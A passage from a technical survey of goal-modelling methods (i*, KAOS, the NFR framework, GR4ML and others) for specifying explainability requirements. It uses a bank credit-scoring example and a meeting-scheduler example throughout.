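The formal check is also limited because the agent in the logic is not much like an applicant. By definition, the agent considers exactly the runs that the system can produce, so it already knows how the system works. It also remembers everything it has seen, keeps count of time and draws every logical conclusion from its observations.

De Landtsheer and van Lamsweerde deliberately make similar assumptions to protect secrets from the strongest possible attacker. In their model, a shopkeeper who sees the payment card refuse a purchase immediately infers that the balance is below the price. Overestimating how well people reason is the cautious choice for secrecy, because if this attacker cannot work out the balance, nobody can.

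It is the optimistic choice for explanations. Finkbeiner and colleagues' prototype classifies rock, paper, scissors as fully explainable even if the players never see each other's moves. A player who loses with rock can infer that the other player chose paper and that scissors would have won. The game fails ICE if we add a fourth move, a well that beats rock and scissors but loses to paper, because the loser can't tell whether paper or a well beat the rock. Most people could follow this reasoning, so both results are plausible.

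They are much less plausible for a credit model. Suppose the model is a fixed program, the applicant knows everything she put on her form, and nothing else affects the score. The ideal reasoner could then work out the model's answer for every other form she might have submitted. If any of those forms would have got her the loan, the bank satisfies ICE without sending her an explanation. To represent an applicant who does not know how the model works, the analyst would have to treat the model's internal settings as hidden variables, like the recruiter's secret preference, and include runs for all the settings the applicant considers possible. The number of states would quickly exceed a few thousand.

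A failed check is therefore more informative than a successful one. If the ideal reasoner cannot tell what would have reversed the refusal, a real applicant with the same observations cannot either, however clearly the bank writes its letter, so the bank has to give her more information. A successful check shows only that the information is available in principle, and the bank would still need to test whether applicants understand what it sends them. Finkbeiner and Siber leave the question of which explanations are relevant to human users to other research.

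## Softgoals and degrees: how i* treats trust and understanding

The variable Understood and the knowledge operator both make understanding all or nothing. But a loan officer may understand part of an explanation, or trust the scoring program more for some applications than for others. KAOS analysts use softgoals for such matters of degree, mainly to compare designs. Softgoals have a larger role in i*, where they always belong to somebody.

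### Actors, dependencies and contributions

Researchers adapted i* so freely that newcomers found it hard to learn, so the community agreed on a common core. Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, define an actor as an autonomous entity that pursues goals, which can be a person, an organisation or a technical system. An actor can want four kinds of thing:

- Goal: a state of affairs with a clear-cut test, such as having decided an application.
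- Quality: an attribute that the actor wants to some degree, such as a fast decision.
- Task: an action that the actor wants someone to carry out, such as checking a file.
- Resource: an object or piece of information that the actor needs for a task, such as an explanation.

Dalpiaz and colleagues replaced the softgoals of the original i* with qualities because people drew the line between goals and softgoals in different places. Qualities are a broader category, since a quality may have an exact measure. Trust has no clear-cut test, so it is still a softgoal in the older sense.

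A dependency between two actors has up to five parts. At the bank, the loan officer depends on the explanation program for an explanation, which gives the first three: the actor who depends, the actor she depends on, and the thing she needs. The fourth is the reason she needs it, which is her task of checking the recommendation against the file. The fifth is how the program will provide it, such as by listing the top five features. The instruction "Show the top five features" lacked the reason, and an analyst who doesn't know the reason may leave it out of the dependency too.

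The kind of dependency also determines how much freedom the developers have. If the officer depends on the program for a task, they must carry it out as prescribed. If she depends on it for a goal, such as being able to find reasons that the file contradicts, they can choose how to achieve it and might come up with something better than a bar chart.

In an i* model, two dependencies cannot share the thing that is needed. If the officer and the refused applicant both need an explanation, the model contains two explanations, because one may succeed where the other fails. This makes it harder to assume that the officer shares the applicant's reason for wanting an explanation.

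Within one actor, AND-refinement and OR-refinement connect goals and tasks, and contribution links show how anything the actor wants affects a quality. There are four kinds:

| Link | What the source provides |
|---|---|
| Make | Sufficient evidence that the quality is satisfied |
| Help | Weak evidence that the quality is satisfied |
| Hurt | Weak evidence against it |
| Break | Sufficient evidence against it |

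These links can only join things that the same actor wants, so a model has to show trust in the scoring program as something a particular actor wants. In the example below, that actor is the bank, which wants its officers to trust the program.

### Propagating labels

i* shares its contribution links with the NFR framework, a method for handling non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system works (its speed or security, for example). In *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of a book published in 2000, Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos call a softgoal "satisficed" if a design meets it well enough. They took the term from Herbert Simon, who used it for solutions that are good enough but may not be the best.

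The analyst chooses a design and works upwards from it, giving each softgoal a label. If a softgoal has only one link below it, a positive link passes the label on and a negative link inverts it. In the chapter's example of a credit card system, storing data uncompressed speeds up responses but takes up more space, so choosing it counts towards the softgoal of fast response and against the softgoal of saving space.

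Most softgoals have several links below them. *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* (van Lamsweerde, 2009) sets out rules for combining these links into one of four final labels. A softgoal is satisficed (S), denied (D), conflicting (C) if there is a case for both, or undetermined (U) if there is a case for neither. Temporary labels include U+ for inconclusive support, U− for inconclusive evidence against the softgoal, and a question mark where the analyst has to decide.

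| Label of the subgoal | Effect on the parent through a positive link | Effect through a negative link |
|---|---|---|
| S | U+ | D |
| D | D | U+ |
| C | ? | ? |
| U | U | U |

One satisficed subgoal gives its parent only inconclusive support, because the parent may need the other subgoals too. If all the subgoals in a refinement are satisficed, so is the parent. Otherwise, the analyst replaces each inconclusive label (U+ or U−) with a final one, and the parent takes the lowest label it received. C (conflicting) is the lowest, followed by U (undetermined), with S (satisficed) and D (denied) tied for highest. A single U therefore prevents the parent from being satisficed or denied.

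### Two explanation designs

Suppose the bank is choosing between a full chart, which shows every input with its value and weight, and a short summary, which gives the two main reasons in plain words. The analyst refines trust into understanding and ease of use, and each of these into two more softgoals.

| Softgoal | Part of | Full chart | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reasons | Understanding | Helps | Hurts |
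| Plain wording | Understanding | Hurts | Helps |
| Quick reading | Ease of use | Hurts | Helps |
| Easy checking against the file | Ease of use | Helps | Hurts |

For the full chart, the labels work out as follows:

1. Complete reasons and easy checking are satisficed. Plain wording and quick reading are denied.
2. Understanding receives U+ from complete reasons and D from plain wording. The analyst cannot tell whether complete reasons make up for difficult wording, so she replaces U+ with U. The lower of U and D is U.
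3. Ease of use receives the same two labels and is also undetermined.
4. Trust receives U twice and is undetermined.

The short summary swaps the signs but leads to the same result. A bolder analyst could have replaced U+ with S in the second step, but understanding would then have had the labels S and D, and the ranking doesn't determine which to choose.

This outcome is common. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) reports that the rules often leave higher-level goals undetermined. The paper compares two designs for an ambulance service that wants to reach incidents fast. Option A makes choosing an ambulance much quicker and more accurate, but it makes taking a call much slower and leaves fewer ambulances available. Option B is better than A on all four softgoals except the speed of choosing an ambulance. The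 paper does not work through the labels, but applying the rules as at the bank gives "undetermined" for both options despite these differences.

### Explanations that help and hurt

The mixed signs in the bank's table are invented, but people do expect explanations to have mixed effects. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, surveyed 107 users of everyday software, 90 from Brazil and 17 from Germany. They asked respondents for three advantages and three disadvantages of receiving explanations, then sorted the answers into categories. The table below adds up the comments in their three largest groups.

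| Subject of the comments | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Information and understanding | 78 | 75 |
| Usability | 73 | 50 |
| Relationship with the system, including trust and control | 56 | 46 |

Some comments contradict each other. Twelve were about explanations saving time, and 16 about explanations taking time. Nine were about explanations giving the user control, and 11 about losing it. Chazette and Schneider call this a "double-edged sword" effect.

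The similar totals don't show that explanations do as much harm as good, because Chazette and Schneider asked every respondent for three of each. The answers are also expectations rather than observed effects, and they come from people comfortable with technology who were thinking about software such as route planners. The survey is better evidence that explanations can help or hurt depending on the circumstances. Respondents complained about explanations that were too technical, too long or unwanted, and two-thirds wanted explanations only on request. Chazette and Schneider argue that designers could prevent most of the harm by following familiar usability rules, such as using the user's own vocabulary. A "hurts" link may therefore apply to badly written explanations rather than to explanations in general.

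Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, collected such effects into a catalogue. They reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines, discussed the results with seven requirements engineers, and listed 57 qualities that explanations may affect. Each has a plus sign, a minus sign or both. At least a dozen have both, including usability, privacy, security and the trust of stakeholders. The catalogue is based on published reports of varying quality, and the engineers' agreement is not an independent measurement of the effects.

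For each sign, the researchers give an example of how the effect might arise. Explanations can make users more effective by helping them understand an option, but less effective by leading them to agree with incorrect suggestions. The bank most needs to avoid the second case. A year later, in *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022), they added a reference model for developers and warned that people often overlook the negative effects. This makes the catalogue useful, since an analyst who sees both signs beside usability knows to look for harm. But she cannot tell from the signs which effect is larger or which to expect at her bank.

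### What a "help" label leaves out

A "help" label records the direction of an effect but not its size, its conditions or the evidence for it. Suppose 60% of officers can tell which of the model's reasons conflict with the file. One new chart raises this to 62% and another raises it to 90%. Both charts help understanding, so an analyst could give them the same label.

The "make" label restores only part of the difference, because Dalpiaz and colleagues define the labels by the strength of the evidence that a quality is satisfied, not by how much the design improves it. The chart that raises the share to 90% might still only "help" if the bank needs 95%.

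The link looks the same regardless of the conditions under which it holds or the evidence for it, though both matter. The full chart may help officers who have half an hour for each application but confuse officers who have two minutes. One analyst may have drawn the link after an experiment with 200 officers, and another after reading a comment in a survey.

The NFR framework partly addresses this by letting the developer attach a written claim to a link and then accept or reject it. In the credit card example, checking each user's right of access slows the system down, and the developer adds the claim "Optimized validation will not hurt response time much." The claim records a condition, that someone optimises the check, and the rough size of the slowdown. The bank's analyst could write that the full chart helps only officers with at least ten minutes to read it, and cite the experiment.

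Such notes would prevent much of the loss when someone else takes over the model. They help less in comparing designs, because the analyst still has to convert each note into one of a few labels. Chung and his co-authors want the developer to control the evaluation so that she can use everything she knows about a link. The result therefore depends on her judgement. The label "undetermined" may mean that the effects cancel out or that nobody knows what they are.

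### Numbers without a meaning

An obvious remedy is to replace the labels with numbers. Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate this with the ambulance options. They score option A at 0.1 for fast call-taking, 0.7 for fast allocation, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for availability, and option B at 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5. They suggest a weight of 3 for getting an ambulance moving quickly, which covers the first two scores, and 5 for sending one from nearby, which covers the other two. If the scores within each pair count equally, the weighted average is 0.40 for A and about 0.53 for B.

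One option now scores highest, but Letier and van Lamsweerde object that nobody can say what it means to satisfy "fast intervention" to degree 0.7. Nobody could check the weights of 3 and 5 either, even after the system was running.

Van Lamsweerde proposes a simple improvement, which is to give each softgoal a *fit criterion*, a measurable standard for how far the system must satisfy it. For a meeting scheduler, the softgoal of bothering people as little as possible might allow at most four interactions per participant, and ideally none. The score is then

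score = 1 − |ideal value − expected value| / maximum acceptable value

Asking people by email when they are free takes two interactions, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Reading their electronic diaries takes none and scores 1. With four such softgoals, email totals 0.74 and diaries total 0.55, although the label rules left both undetermined.

The scores now refer to things we can count, but the weights are still a matter of judgement. Van Lamsweerde gives a weight of 0.5 to accurate information about when people are free and 0.3 to getting it quickly. If those weights were 0.2 and 0.6, diaries would win by 0.71 to 0.62. It is reasonable for the choice to depend on the weights if they represent what the organisation values, but the organisation should know that it does.

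### Measuring partial satisfaction

Letier and van Lamsweerde's own method attaches a *quality variable* and an *objective function* to a goal, rather than a general-purpose score. A quality variable is a quantity that varies from case to case, with a definition of what counts as a case. An objective function is a figure, calculated from the quality variable, that the organisation wants to maximise or minimise, usually with a target.

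If the goal is to get an ambulance to every incident within 14 minutes, the cases are reported incidents and the quality variable is the response time. One objective function is the share of incidents reached within 14 minutes, for which the British government had set a target of 95%. Another is the share reached within 8 minutes, with a target of 50%.

Equations then connect each goal's variables to those of its subgoals. The response time is the time taken to mobilise an ambulance, plus the expected journey time, plus any delay on the way. For the milestone pattern, in which a system reaches a target by way of an intermediate stage, the equations are

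- total delay = delay in the first stage + delay in the second stage
- failure overall = failure in the first stage or failure in the second stage

Software can calculate the objective functions for each design from estimates of the lowest-level variables. Letier and van Lamsweerde did this for three versions of the ambulance service, using plausible but fictitious estimates.

| System | Within 8 minutes | Within 14 minutes |
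|---|---|---|
| Paper-based | 30% | 84% |
| Automated call-taking and allocation | 47% | 93% |
| Automated mobilisation as well | 52% | 95% |

They also tested how much the last result depended on good data. When they raised the rates of three kinds of error, such as the system treating a busy ambulance as free, from 1 or 2% to between 5 and 10%, the figures fell to 45% and 90%. The statement "accurate records help fast intervention" leaves out the size of this effect.

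They present the figures as a way to compare designs, not as accurate forecasts. At that point they had applied the method to two systems, the ambulance service and a mine pump, and had not yet checked it against operational data. But such a check is possible. If the model predicted that 95% of ambulances would arrive on time and only 80% did, the service would know that an estimate or an equation was wrong.

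### The loan officer in numbers

The same method works for the loan officer's milestones. The cases are the model's wrong recommendations, and the objective function is the share of these that officers override. The rates below are invented, and each is conditional on the case having passed all the earlier stages.

| Stage | Conditional rate | Share of wrong recommendations remaining |
|---|---|---|
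| Explanation shown | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Explanation faithful to the model | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Explanation understood | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Error recognised | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Decision changed | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The last figure is the product of all five rates, 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30. Although no single rate is below 0.6, about seven out of ten wrong recommendations get through.

The calculation also helps the bank decide what to improve. If the software always displayed a faithful explanation, the result would rise only to 0.34, while raising understanding from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring the result to 0.40. An i* model would show only that both changes help.

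The 0.30 figure covers only errors that officers catch through the explanation. They might notice some of the others by reading the file. If they caught a fifth of the remaining 70% that way, the total would be 44%. To find out how much the explanation adds, the bank would have to compare these officers with others who see no explanation.

The bank needs a second objective function for the goal of not overriding correct recommendations. Letier and van Lamsweerde use two variables for the mine's alarm, one for failing to sound when the water is too high and another for sounding when it is not. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Officers who override 30 of the wrong ones and 5% of the 900 correct ones improve 30 decisions and worsen 45.

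### What the bank has to measure

0.6 is meaningful only if the bank specifies what counts as a case, what counts as understanding and how long the officer has. The bank could reuse the applications with planted errors from the quiz test, count an explanation as understood if the officer can tell which listed reason the file contradicts, and allow her an hour. Another bank could then repeat the measurement. The program can log the first and last stages, and the bank can test faithfulness by checking whether the explanation lists the planted reason.

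The recognition rate of 0.7 would probably be lower for real errors, because some of them, unlike the planted ones, are not visible in the file.

The bank also has to measure the rates on the same cases, or at least be careful about combining them. Multiplying conditional rates is exact. Multiplying rates from separate tests is exact only if success at one stage makes no difference to success at the next, and it often does. Suppose half the applications are simple and half are complex:

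- Simple: officers understand 90% of explanations, and recognise the error in 90% of those cases.
- Complex: officers understand 30%, and recognise the error in 50% of those cases.

The average rates are 0.6 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.42, but the true share of errors recognised is 0.48. This is because most of the explanations officers understand are for simple applications, where errors are also easier to recognise.

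Dependence between safeguards can also weaken protection. Letier and van Lamsweerde discovered that their mine design used the same water sensor to start the pump and to sound the alarm if the pump failed. One broken sensor would disable both, so the protection was much weaker than with two independent sensors. At the bank, a second officer reviewing decisions gives less protection than the separate rates suggest if she relies on the same misleading chart as the first officer.

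### Why trust is harder to measure

"Share of wrong recommendations overridden" is a fraction of countable events. The count will have gaps where the bank refused the applicant, but the bank knows what data is missing. Trust has no such definition. The bank could ask officers to rate their trust from 1 to 5 or count how often they follow the program, but these two measures can move in opposite directions. An officer who learns where the model fails may follow it less often yet rate her trust higher, because she now knows when to rely on it.

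The bank could settle the matter with a fit criterion, such as overriding at least half of the wrong recommendations and at most 2% of the correct ones. But this criterion measures reliance, which is only one part of trust. Two officers could meet it equally well, one because she understands the model's weaknesses and the other because her manager has told her to override every refusal of an applicant with a short credit history. If the developers then correct how the model treats short credit histories, the first officer can adjust, but the second will keep overriding refusals that are now correct. If the analyst keeps trust in the i* model as the softgoal above the two rates, the bank has a reason to ask why officers override recommendations as well as how often.

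## Goal models built for explanation requirements

The i* models of the full chart and the short summary help the bank compare two designs, but they leave out the questions people will ask, the information that answers those questions and the person who has to supply it. *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models* (Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends i* to represent all three. Liaskos and colleagues treat explaining as something the system does, so an analyst can refine it into tasks, whereas most requirements engineers had treated explainability as a quality, like speed or security.

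### One question about a meeting

The main example is a system for scheduling meetings. An initiator decides to hold a meeting and lists the potential participants. An organizer then finds a date by reading people's online calendars or having a secretary phone them.

Anyone who asks about another actor's actions has an *explainee role*. A participant becomes the initiator's explainee when she wonders why her name is on the list. Her explanation goal is to have an explanation of "why agents are (not) in the pool" of potential participants.

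Suppose Anita is on the list for a university promotion meeting and wants to know why. The framework takes her from the goal to an answer in six steps:

1. The analyst delegates the explanation goal to the initiator, because she decides whom to list.
2. The analyst refines the goal into *rendering tasks*, which produce answers. One describes whether a person is on the list, and another justifies it.
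3. Each rendering task has question templates. Anita's question fits "Why is [p] a potential participant for meeting [m] in [e]?", where p is a person, m is a meeting and e is a history, meaning the sequence of tasks performed.
4. The answer template starts with a *guard*, a condition for giving this answer. Here the condition is that Anita is on the list.
5. A *query* searches for a recorded justification for including her. It finds that she is the elected recording secretary.
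6. The last part of the template puts the result into a sentence. Anita reads that, according to the initiator, she is on the list because she is the elected recording secretary.

### A requirement to record reasons in advance

The fifth step works only if somebody has recorded the justification. The system can schedule the meeting without one, so an analyst who modelled only the scheduling would have no reason to ask for it. The analyst therefore works back from Anita's question and adds an *information-gathering task*, "Enter Detailed Justifications", which the initiator performs before anyone asks. The developers then know to give the initiator somewhere to type a reason for each name.

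In KAOS terms, the program could not realize the explanation goal because it could not observe the initiator's reasons. The new task makes those reasons observable, much as the wheel sensor gave the autopilot information it had lacked.

The bank needs a similar task for its loan officer. If she refuses an applicant whom the model recommended approving, and the applicant asks why a month later, analysing the model will not reveal her reason, so she has to write it down when she decides. This does not help when she follows the model, because the model supplies no reason for her to record, and an explanation method has to reconstruct one from the model's behaviour.

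The refinement also relies on the domain assumption that the initiator enters her real reason. She could type "relevant expertise" beside every name. Anita can at least see from the phrase "according to the initiator" whose account she is reading.

The published templates meet only part of the explanation goal. The goal includes explaining why people are *not* in the pool, but the guard in Anita's template holds only for people who are in it, and the initiator records reasons only for including people. A colleague who was left out can learn that she is not on the list, but not why. This refinement would fail KAOS's completeness test. The gap matters for the bank because a refused applicant is in the same position as that colleague. Liaskos and colleagues plan to add explanations of expected actions that did not occur, including counterfactual explanations.

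The example has no goal above the explanation goal. Anita may want to know what to prepare for the meeting, in which case the answer is enough. If she wants to get out of the meeting, she also needs to know whether somebody else could take the minutes. i* allows an analyst to add such a domain goal, but the framework does not require one.

The goal also counts as met once Anita has acquired the explanation, even if she doesn't understand it. *In Terms of Explainability* goes further by requiring self-explaining systems to have a way to monitor whether the person has reached the explanation goal or needs more information.

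### The goal tree as an answer

In the work described so far, developers use the goal tree to plan what explanations the system should produce and how. Liaskos and colleagues also use the tree as the content of explanations. When people ask questions that no analyst has prepared a template for, the program can often answer them from the goals and links in the model.

It does so with six axioms. The one for refinement is

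explains(y, x, e) ← satisfiedIn(x, e) ∧ refinedBy(y, x)

Goal y explains goal x in history e if x is a subgoal of y and the tasks in e achieved x. The answer to one question can become the subject of the next. In a longer technical report on the framework, Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues trace such a chain from collecting one person's timetable to collecting everyone's to scheduling the meeting. An analyst who asks why somebody wants a goal also moves up the tree, but to find missing goals, while the person receiving the explanation finds goals that the analyst has already entered.

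The examples in the table come mainly from a simulated meeting. Abdul is the initiator, Matilda is the organizer, Alex is the secretary, and Amr and Naya are participants.

| Axiom | What explains an action or goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal that a task serves | Matilda read Amr's calendar because she wanted his timetable |
| 2 | The parent of a subgoal | She wanted his timetable because she wanted everyone's |
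| 3 | Another actor's request | She wanted to schedule the meeting because Abdul asked her to |
| 4 | A later step that depends on this one | She collected timetables because she had to choose a date |
| 5 | The lack of another option | Alex phoned Naya because Naya has no online calendar |
| 6 | A preference between options | Matilda used Amr's calendar because she wanted to schedule quickly |

To generate the simulated history, Liaskos and colleagues translated the model into Golog, a language for programming actions and their effects. They could then ask the system questions before anyone had built it. The program has no information about why somebody is asking, so it returns every answer the axioms allow. One answer to why Matilda read Amr's calendar was that Abdul wanted people to attend the meeting. Liaskos and colleagues consider this too remote to interest anyone, and suggest limiting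 how far up the tree the program searches.

An analyst can plan good explanations with a rough goal model of the system, but if the program uses the model to explain what happened, the model has to match what the system did. Liaskos and colleagues therefore assume that developers implement the system exactly as modelled, that the system logs every task, and that each meeting has its own identifier. In *Runtime Goal Models*, Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues had already criticised proposals for adaptive systems that consult goal models while running, because these proposals used design documents for purposes other than design.

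At the bank, the axioms could explain the procedure around the scoring model. An applicant who asks why the bank wanted a second payslip could learn that an officer needed it to confirm her income. The axioms would explain the score itself poorly. The model scored her application because the bank wanted to decide whether to lend, but this is equally true of everyone the bank approved. Her low score came from weights the model had learned, and those weights are not subgoals of any goal in the tree. Liaskos and colleagues leave learning-based systems to future work. For now, a bank can use the tree to plan its explanations of the score, but it needs a method such as SHAP to supply their content.

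### Why the organizer phoned

Axioms 5 and 6 deal with OR-refinements. The parent goal explains why Matilda collected Amr's timetable, but not why she used a calendar to do it, because phoning him would have met the goal just as well.

Liaskos and colleagues wrote a template for the opposite case, in which a participant asks why the organizer had someone phoned instead of checking that person's calendar. In the model, phoning helps inclusivity and reading calendars helps quick scheduling. The initiator can ask the organizer to promote inclusivity, quick scheduling, both or neither.

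| Does the person keep a calendar? | Qualities the initiator promotes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Phoning was the only option |
| Yes | Inclusivity | Phoning supports inclusivity |
| Yes | Neither | No guidelines, so no conclusive explanation |
| Yes | Both | Conflicting guidelines, so no conclusive explanation |
| Yes | Quick scheduling | The choice went against the guidelines, so no conclusive explanation |

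When both options are available, three of the four combinations of guidelines give no conclusive explanation. Even the answer about inclusivity is only plausible, because it shows that phoning agreed with the initiator's wishes but not that the organizer phoned for that reason. In many goal models, a separate optimization procedure chooses among the alternatives by evaluating the whole plan at once. The technical report by Liaskos and colleagues compares this to packing a knapsack. There may be no simple explanation for why a certain object went in, because the choice depended on the size and weight of everything else.

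As written, Axiom 6 is less strict than the template because it does not require the chosen option to be preferred. It counts a choice as explained if no other option was both possible and preferred. If the initiator promotes neither quality, the calendar is not preferred, so the axiom counts the phone call as explained even though phoning is not preferred either. Adding the condition that phoning is preferred would make the axiom match the template.

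The answer "no conclusive explanation available" is better than an invented reason, but the reason for the choice is still missing. Keeping the whole tree does not prevent this loss, because the reason was never in the model. In the aircraft example, by contrast, the engineer could have found the missing purpose further up a complete tree.

### Attribution or counterfactual?

The bank faces such a choice when it explains a refusal. Its goal is for the applicant to receive an explanation of the model's recommendation, and its program can provide either a feature attribution or a counterfactual. Suppose the analyst adds two qualities to the goal model, complete reasons and usable advice. An attribution helps with the first because it covers every input, and a counterfactual helps with the second because it describes a change that would have led to approval.

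Suppose an applicant asks why the bank sends counterfactuals. If the bank's guidelines promote usable advice but not complete reasons, a template like the one for phone calls provides an answer. But a bank would probably promote both, in which case the guidelines conflict and the template provides no conclusive explanation.

The bank may still have had a good reason, such as lawyers who preferred counterfactuals or developers who already had a program that generates them. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) maps the many legal demands on explanations alongside the technical ones. An analyst who wrote down only the two qualities would have missed such reasons.

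Two banks could have identical goal models and both send counterfactuals. One might have chosen them because most of its refused applicants apply again, the other because it feared that a full list of weights would help fraudsters. If applicants at both banks started to contest their refusals instead of reapplying, the first bank would lose its reason for sending counterfactuals and should reconsider. The second would still have its reason, although it might need another way to help people contest. A developer with only the goal model would treat the two banks alike.

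### Claims that record the choice

An earlier extension of i* records the reason as a claim attached to the model. In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues took this idea from the NFR framework and added a way to check claims while the system runs.

One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean at night or when the apartment is empty. Cleaning at night saves money on electricity, but someone who gets up could trip over the robot. Cleaning when the apartment is empty avoids that danger but costs more if people are out only during the day. Each option helps one softgoal and hurts the other, so the model doesn't determine which to choose.

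The developers break the deadlock with the claim "No tripping hazard", which lets them disregard the harm from cleaning at night. They cannot verify the claim in advance, so they refine it until they reach statements the robot can monitor, namely that the light level stays constant and that the robot detects no shock. If somebody turns on a light, the claim fails and the robot switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty.

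Suppose the owners later find that the robot costs more to run than expected. The explanation is that the robot must not trip anyone and has been unable to clean at night because people keep turning on the lights. This explanation includes the choice, the reason for it and the event that changed it.

Bencomo and colleagues also apply claims to GridStix, a sensor network that predicts floods on rivers in Britain. In laboratory tests, WiFi made the network more resilient than Bluetooth did but used more power. Developers therefore chose WiFi for use during floods and recorded the claim that Bluetooth would be too risky then. The claim records an inference they were unsure of, from laboratory data to a real river.

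The first bank could attach the claim "most refused applicants want to reapply" to its choice of counterfactuals. It could then refine the claim into two checkable statements: at least half of refused applicants apply again within a year, and fewer than one in ten complain. If either turns out to be false, the bank has to review its choice.

These statements are imperfect substitutes for what applicants want. People may not complain because they do not know how to, or may not reapply because another bank lent to them. The claim also concerns most applicants, so even if it is true, a counterfactual may not be right for a particular applicant. But developers can see from the claim which fact about applicants the design depends on, which they could not see from the goal model alone.

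### Other goal languages for machine learning

Liaskos and colleagues designed their framework for software in general, but several other languages use i* or similar goal models specifically for machine learning. *Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i\** (Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues, 2024 i* workshop) presents a language for choosing explanation methods. *Using Conceptual Modeling to Drive Machine Learning Solutions Development* (Nalchigar and Yu) describes GR4ML, which connects business goals to algorithms and data. *Managing Trade-offs in the Nested Iterative Cycles of Responsible AI* (Sothilingam, Pant and Yu) models conflicts between goals such as fairness and accuracy.

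| Language | Levels | Link from a domain goal to an explanation task | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaskos and colleagues | Explanation goals, tasks, questions and answers | Starts at the explanation goal | Simulation and prototype of the meeting example |
| Navarro and colleagues | Explanation goals and tasks, qualities, indicators | Possible, but the goal types do not record a person's purpose | Illustration with one medical project |
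| GR4ML | Business goals, decisions, questions, insights, algorithms, data | No explanation task | Case study in health care |
| Sothilingam and colleagues | Business and technical goals, techniques, softgoals | No explanation task; explainability is a softgoal | Illustration with a published medical case |

Navarro and colleagues distinguish end users, who interact with an explanation, from recipients, whom those interactions affect. At the bank, the loan officer would be an end user and the applicant a recipient. Their model also classifies explanation goals by scope (one prediction or the whole model) and by level of detail. Its explanation tasks have types such as "text", "visual" and "example", which describe the form of an output rather than what a person does with it.

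One of their indicators of quality is that "identical objects must have identical explanations". This is a sensible test of an explanation method, since a program that gives different weights for the same application on different days is unreliable. It would be a poor rule for the explanations the bank sends to applicants, because two people with identical files may need different explanations if one wants to contest the refusal and the other wants to reapply.

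Navarro and colleagues illustrate the language with a project on diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A neurologist wants to know which of 19 sensors on a patient's head most influenced the diagnosis, and to communicate the result to the patient. The researchers designed a screen for this, but they assumed an "ideal context" that ignores the project's practical constraints. The example shows that the language can describe a neurologist's needs, but it doesn't show that the neurologist would understand the diagnosis better.

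They built on a framework by Li and Han (2023), who used iStar to recommend explanation methods. The framework groups its concepts into context, problem and solution, and already includes scope and level of detail. An analyst can therefore go from a description of the situation to a method. But *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* (Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, 2026) describes this work as focused on technical explainability and analysis of the model, which leaves little room for what an applicant does with the explanation afterwards.

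Mestre and colleagues (2025) use goal models to fit explainability requirements to stakeholders at each level of automation, from systems in which AI supports a human decision to systems in which it decides alone. They treat explainability as a non-functional requirement and call their conceptual framework a first approach. The level of automation matters to the bank because an officer who reviews each recommendation can look at the applicant's file, while an applicant whom the program refuses automatically may have only the letter.

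GR4ML has the most detailed path from a business goal to a program. According to the University of Toronto, where Nalchigar and Yu developed it, an analyst starts with a strategic goal, identifies the decisions it involves, and asks what the people making those decisions need to know. These needs are called question goals. For the bank, the path might be:

- Strategic goal: lend profitably.
- Decision goal: approve or refuse this application.
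- Question goal: how likely is the applicant to repay?
- Insight: a model that predicts repayment.
- Analytics goal: predict whether the applicant will repay.
- Algorithm: a method for training the model.

A question goal resembles an explanation goal, since somebody needs to know something to make a decision. But the question here is about the applicant, and the model is used to answer it, whereas "Why did the model give her a low score?" is about the model itself. An analyst could write this as another question goal, because GR4ML allows "why" questions about the past, but the language has no element for the task of explaining the model. A wish for interpretability would instead appear as a softgoal that influences the choice of algorithm.

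GR4ML also has the strongest evaluation among these languages. In a health care case study, modellers who had not seen an existing analytics product arrived at a description of it from the goals and questions they collected. They also found requirements that the team would otherwise have missed. This is better evidence than an example invented to suit the language, but it is one case, and the feedback came from participants. Nalchigar and Yu also report weaknesses, including a lack of guidance on how much to include in a goal model and no support for prioritising requirements.

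A similar test would suit the explanation languages. Analysts could model the needs of a bank's applicants without seeing its existing refusal letters, then compare the explanations they specified with those letters and with applicants' complaints about the letters.

Sothilingam and colleagues criticise GR4ML for neglecting trade-offs between goals. They add three elements to a goal model: sensors, which collect information for a decision; actuators, which are settings that the decision changes; and loops, which repeat until the result meets a stopping criterion. In their main example, a hospital's model predicts which patients will die within 12 months, so staff can offer them advance care planning. Developers may compress the patient data with principal component analysis, which replaces many variables with a few combined ones. This can reduce noise but make predictions less fair to some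 groups. The sensor measures how much of the data's variation the combined variables retain, and the actuator is the number of combined variables.

For the loan officer's chart, the sensor could be the share of planted errors that officers find, and the actuator could be the number of features on the chart. The bank would adjust that number until officers found, say, 80% of the errors. Unlike the instruction "Show the top five features", this model records the information behind the choice of five features, but it does not record why the bank considered 80% enough.

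Explanations can also be specified without goal models. In *Personalized Explainability Requirements Analysis Framework for AI-enabled Systems*, Quah, Chiam and Md Sari use short user stories for four groups of stakeholders, namely developers, subject experts, decision makers and affected users. They first multiply the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity, each rated from 1 to 5, and require fuller explanations where the result is higher. Stakeholders then see prototypes of the explanations and correct the stories. Quah and colleagues tried the method with representatives of all four groups in a case study of a heart-disease prediction system and concluded that it was feasible. Prototypes can reveal a purpose that the analyst has missed, and an analyst using i* could use them too.

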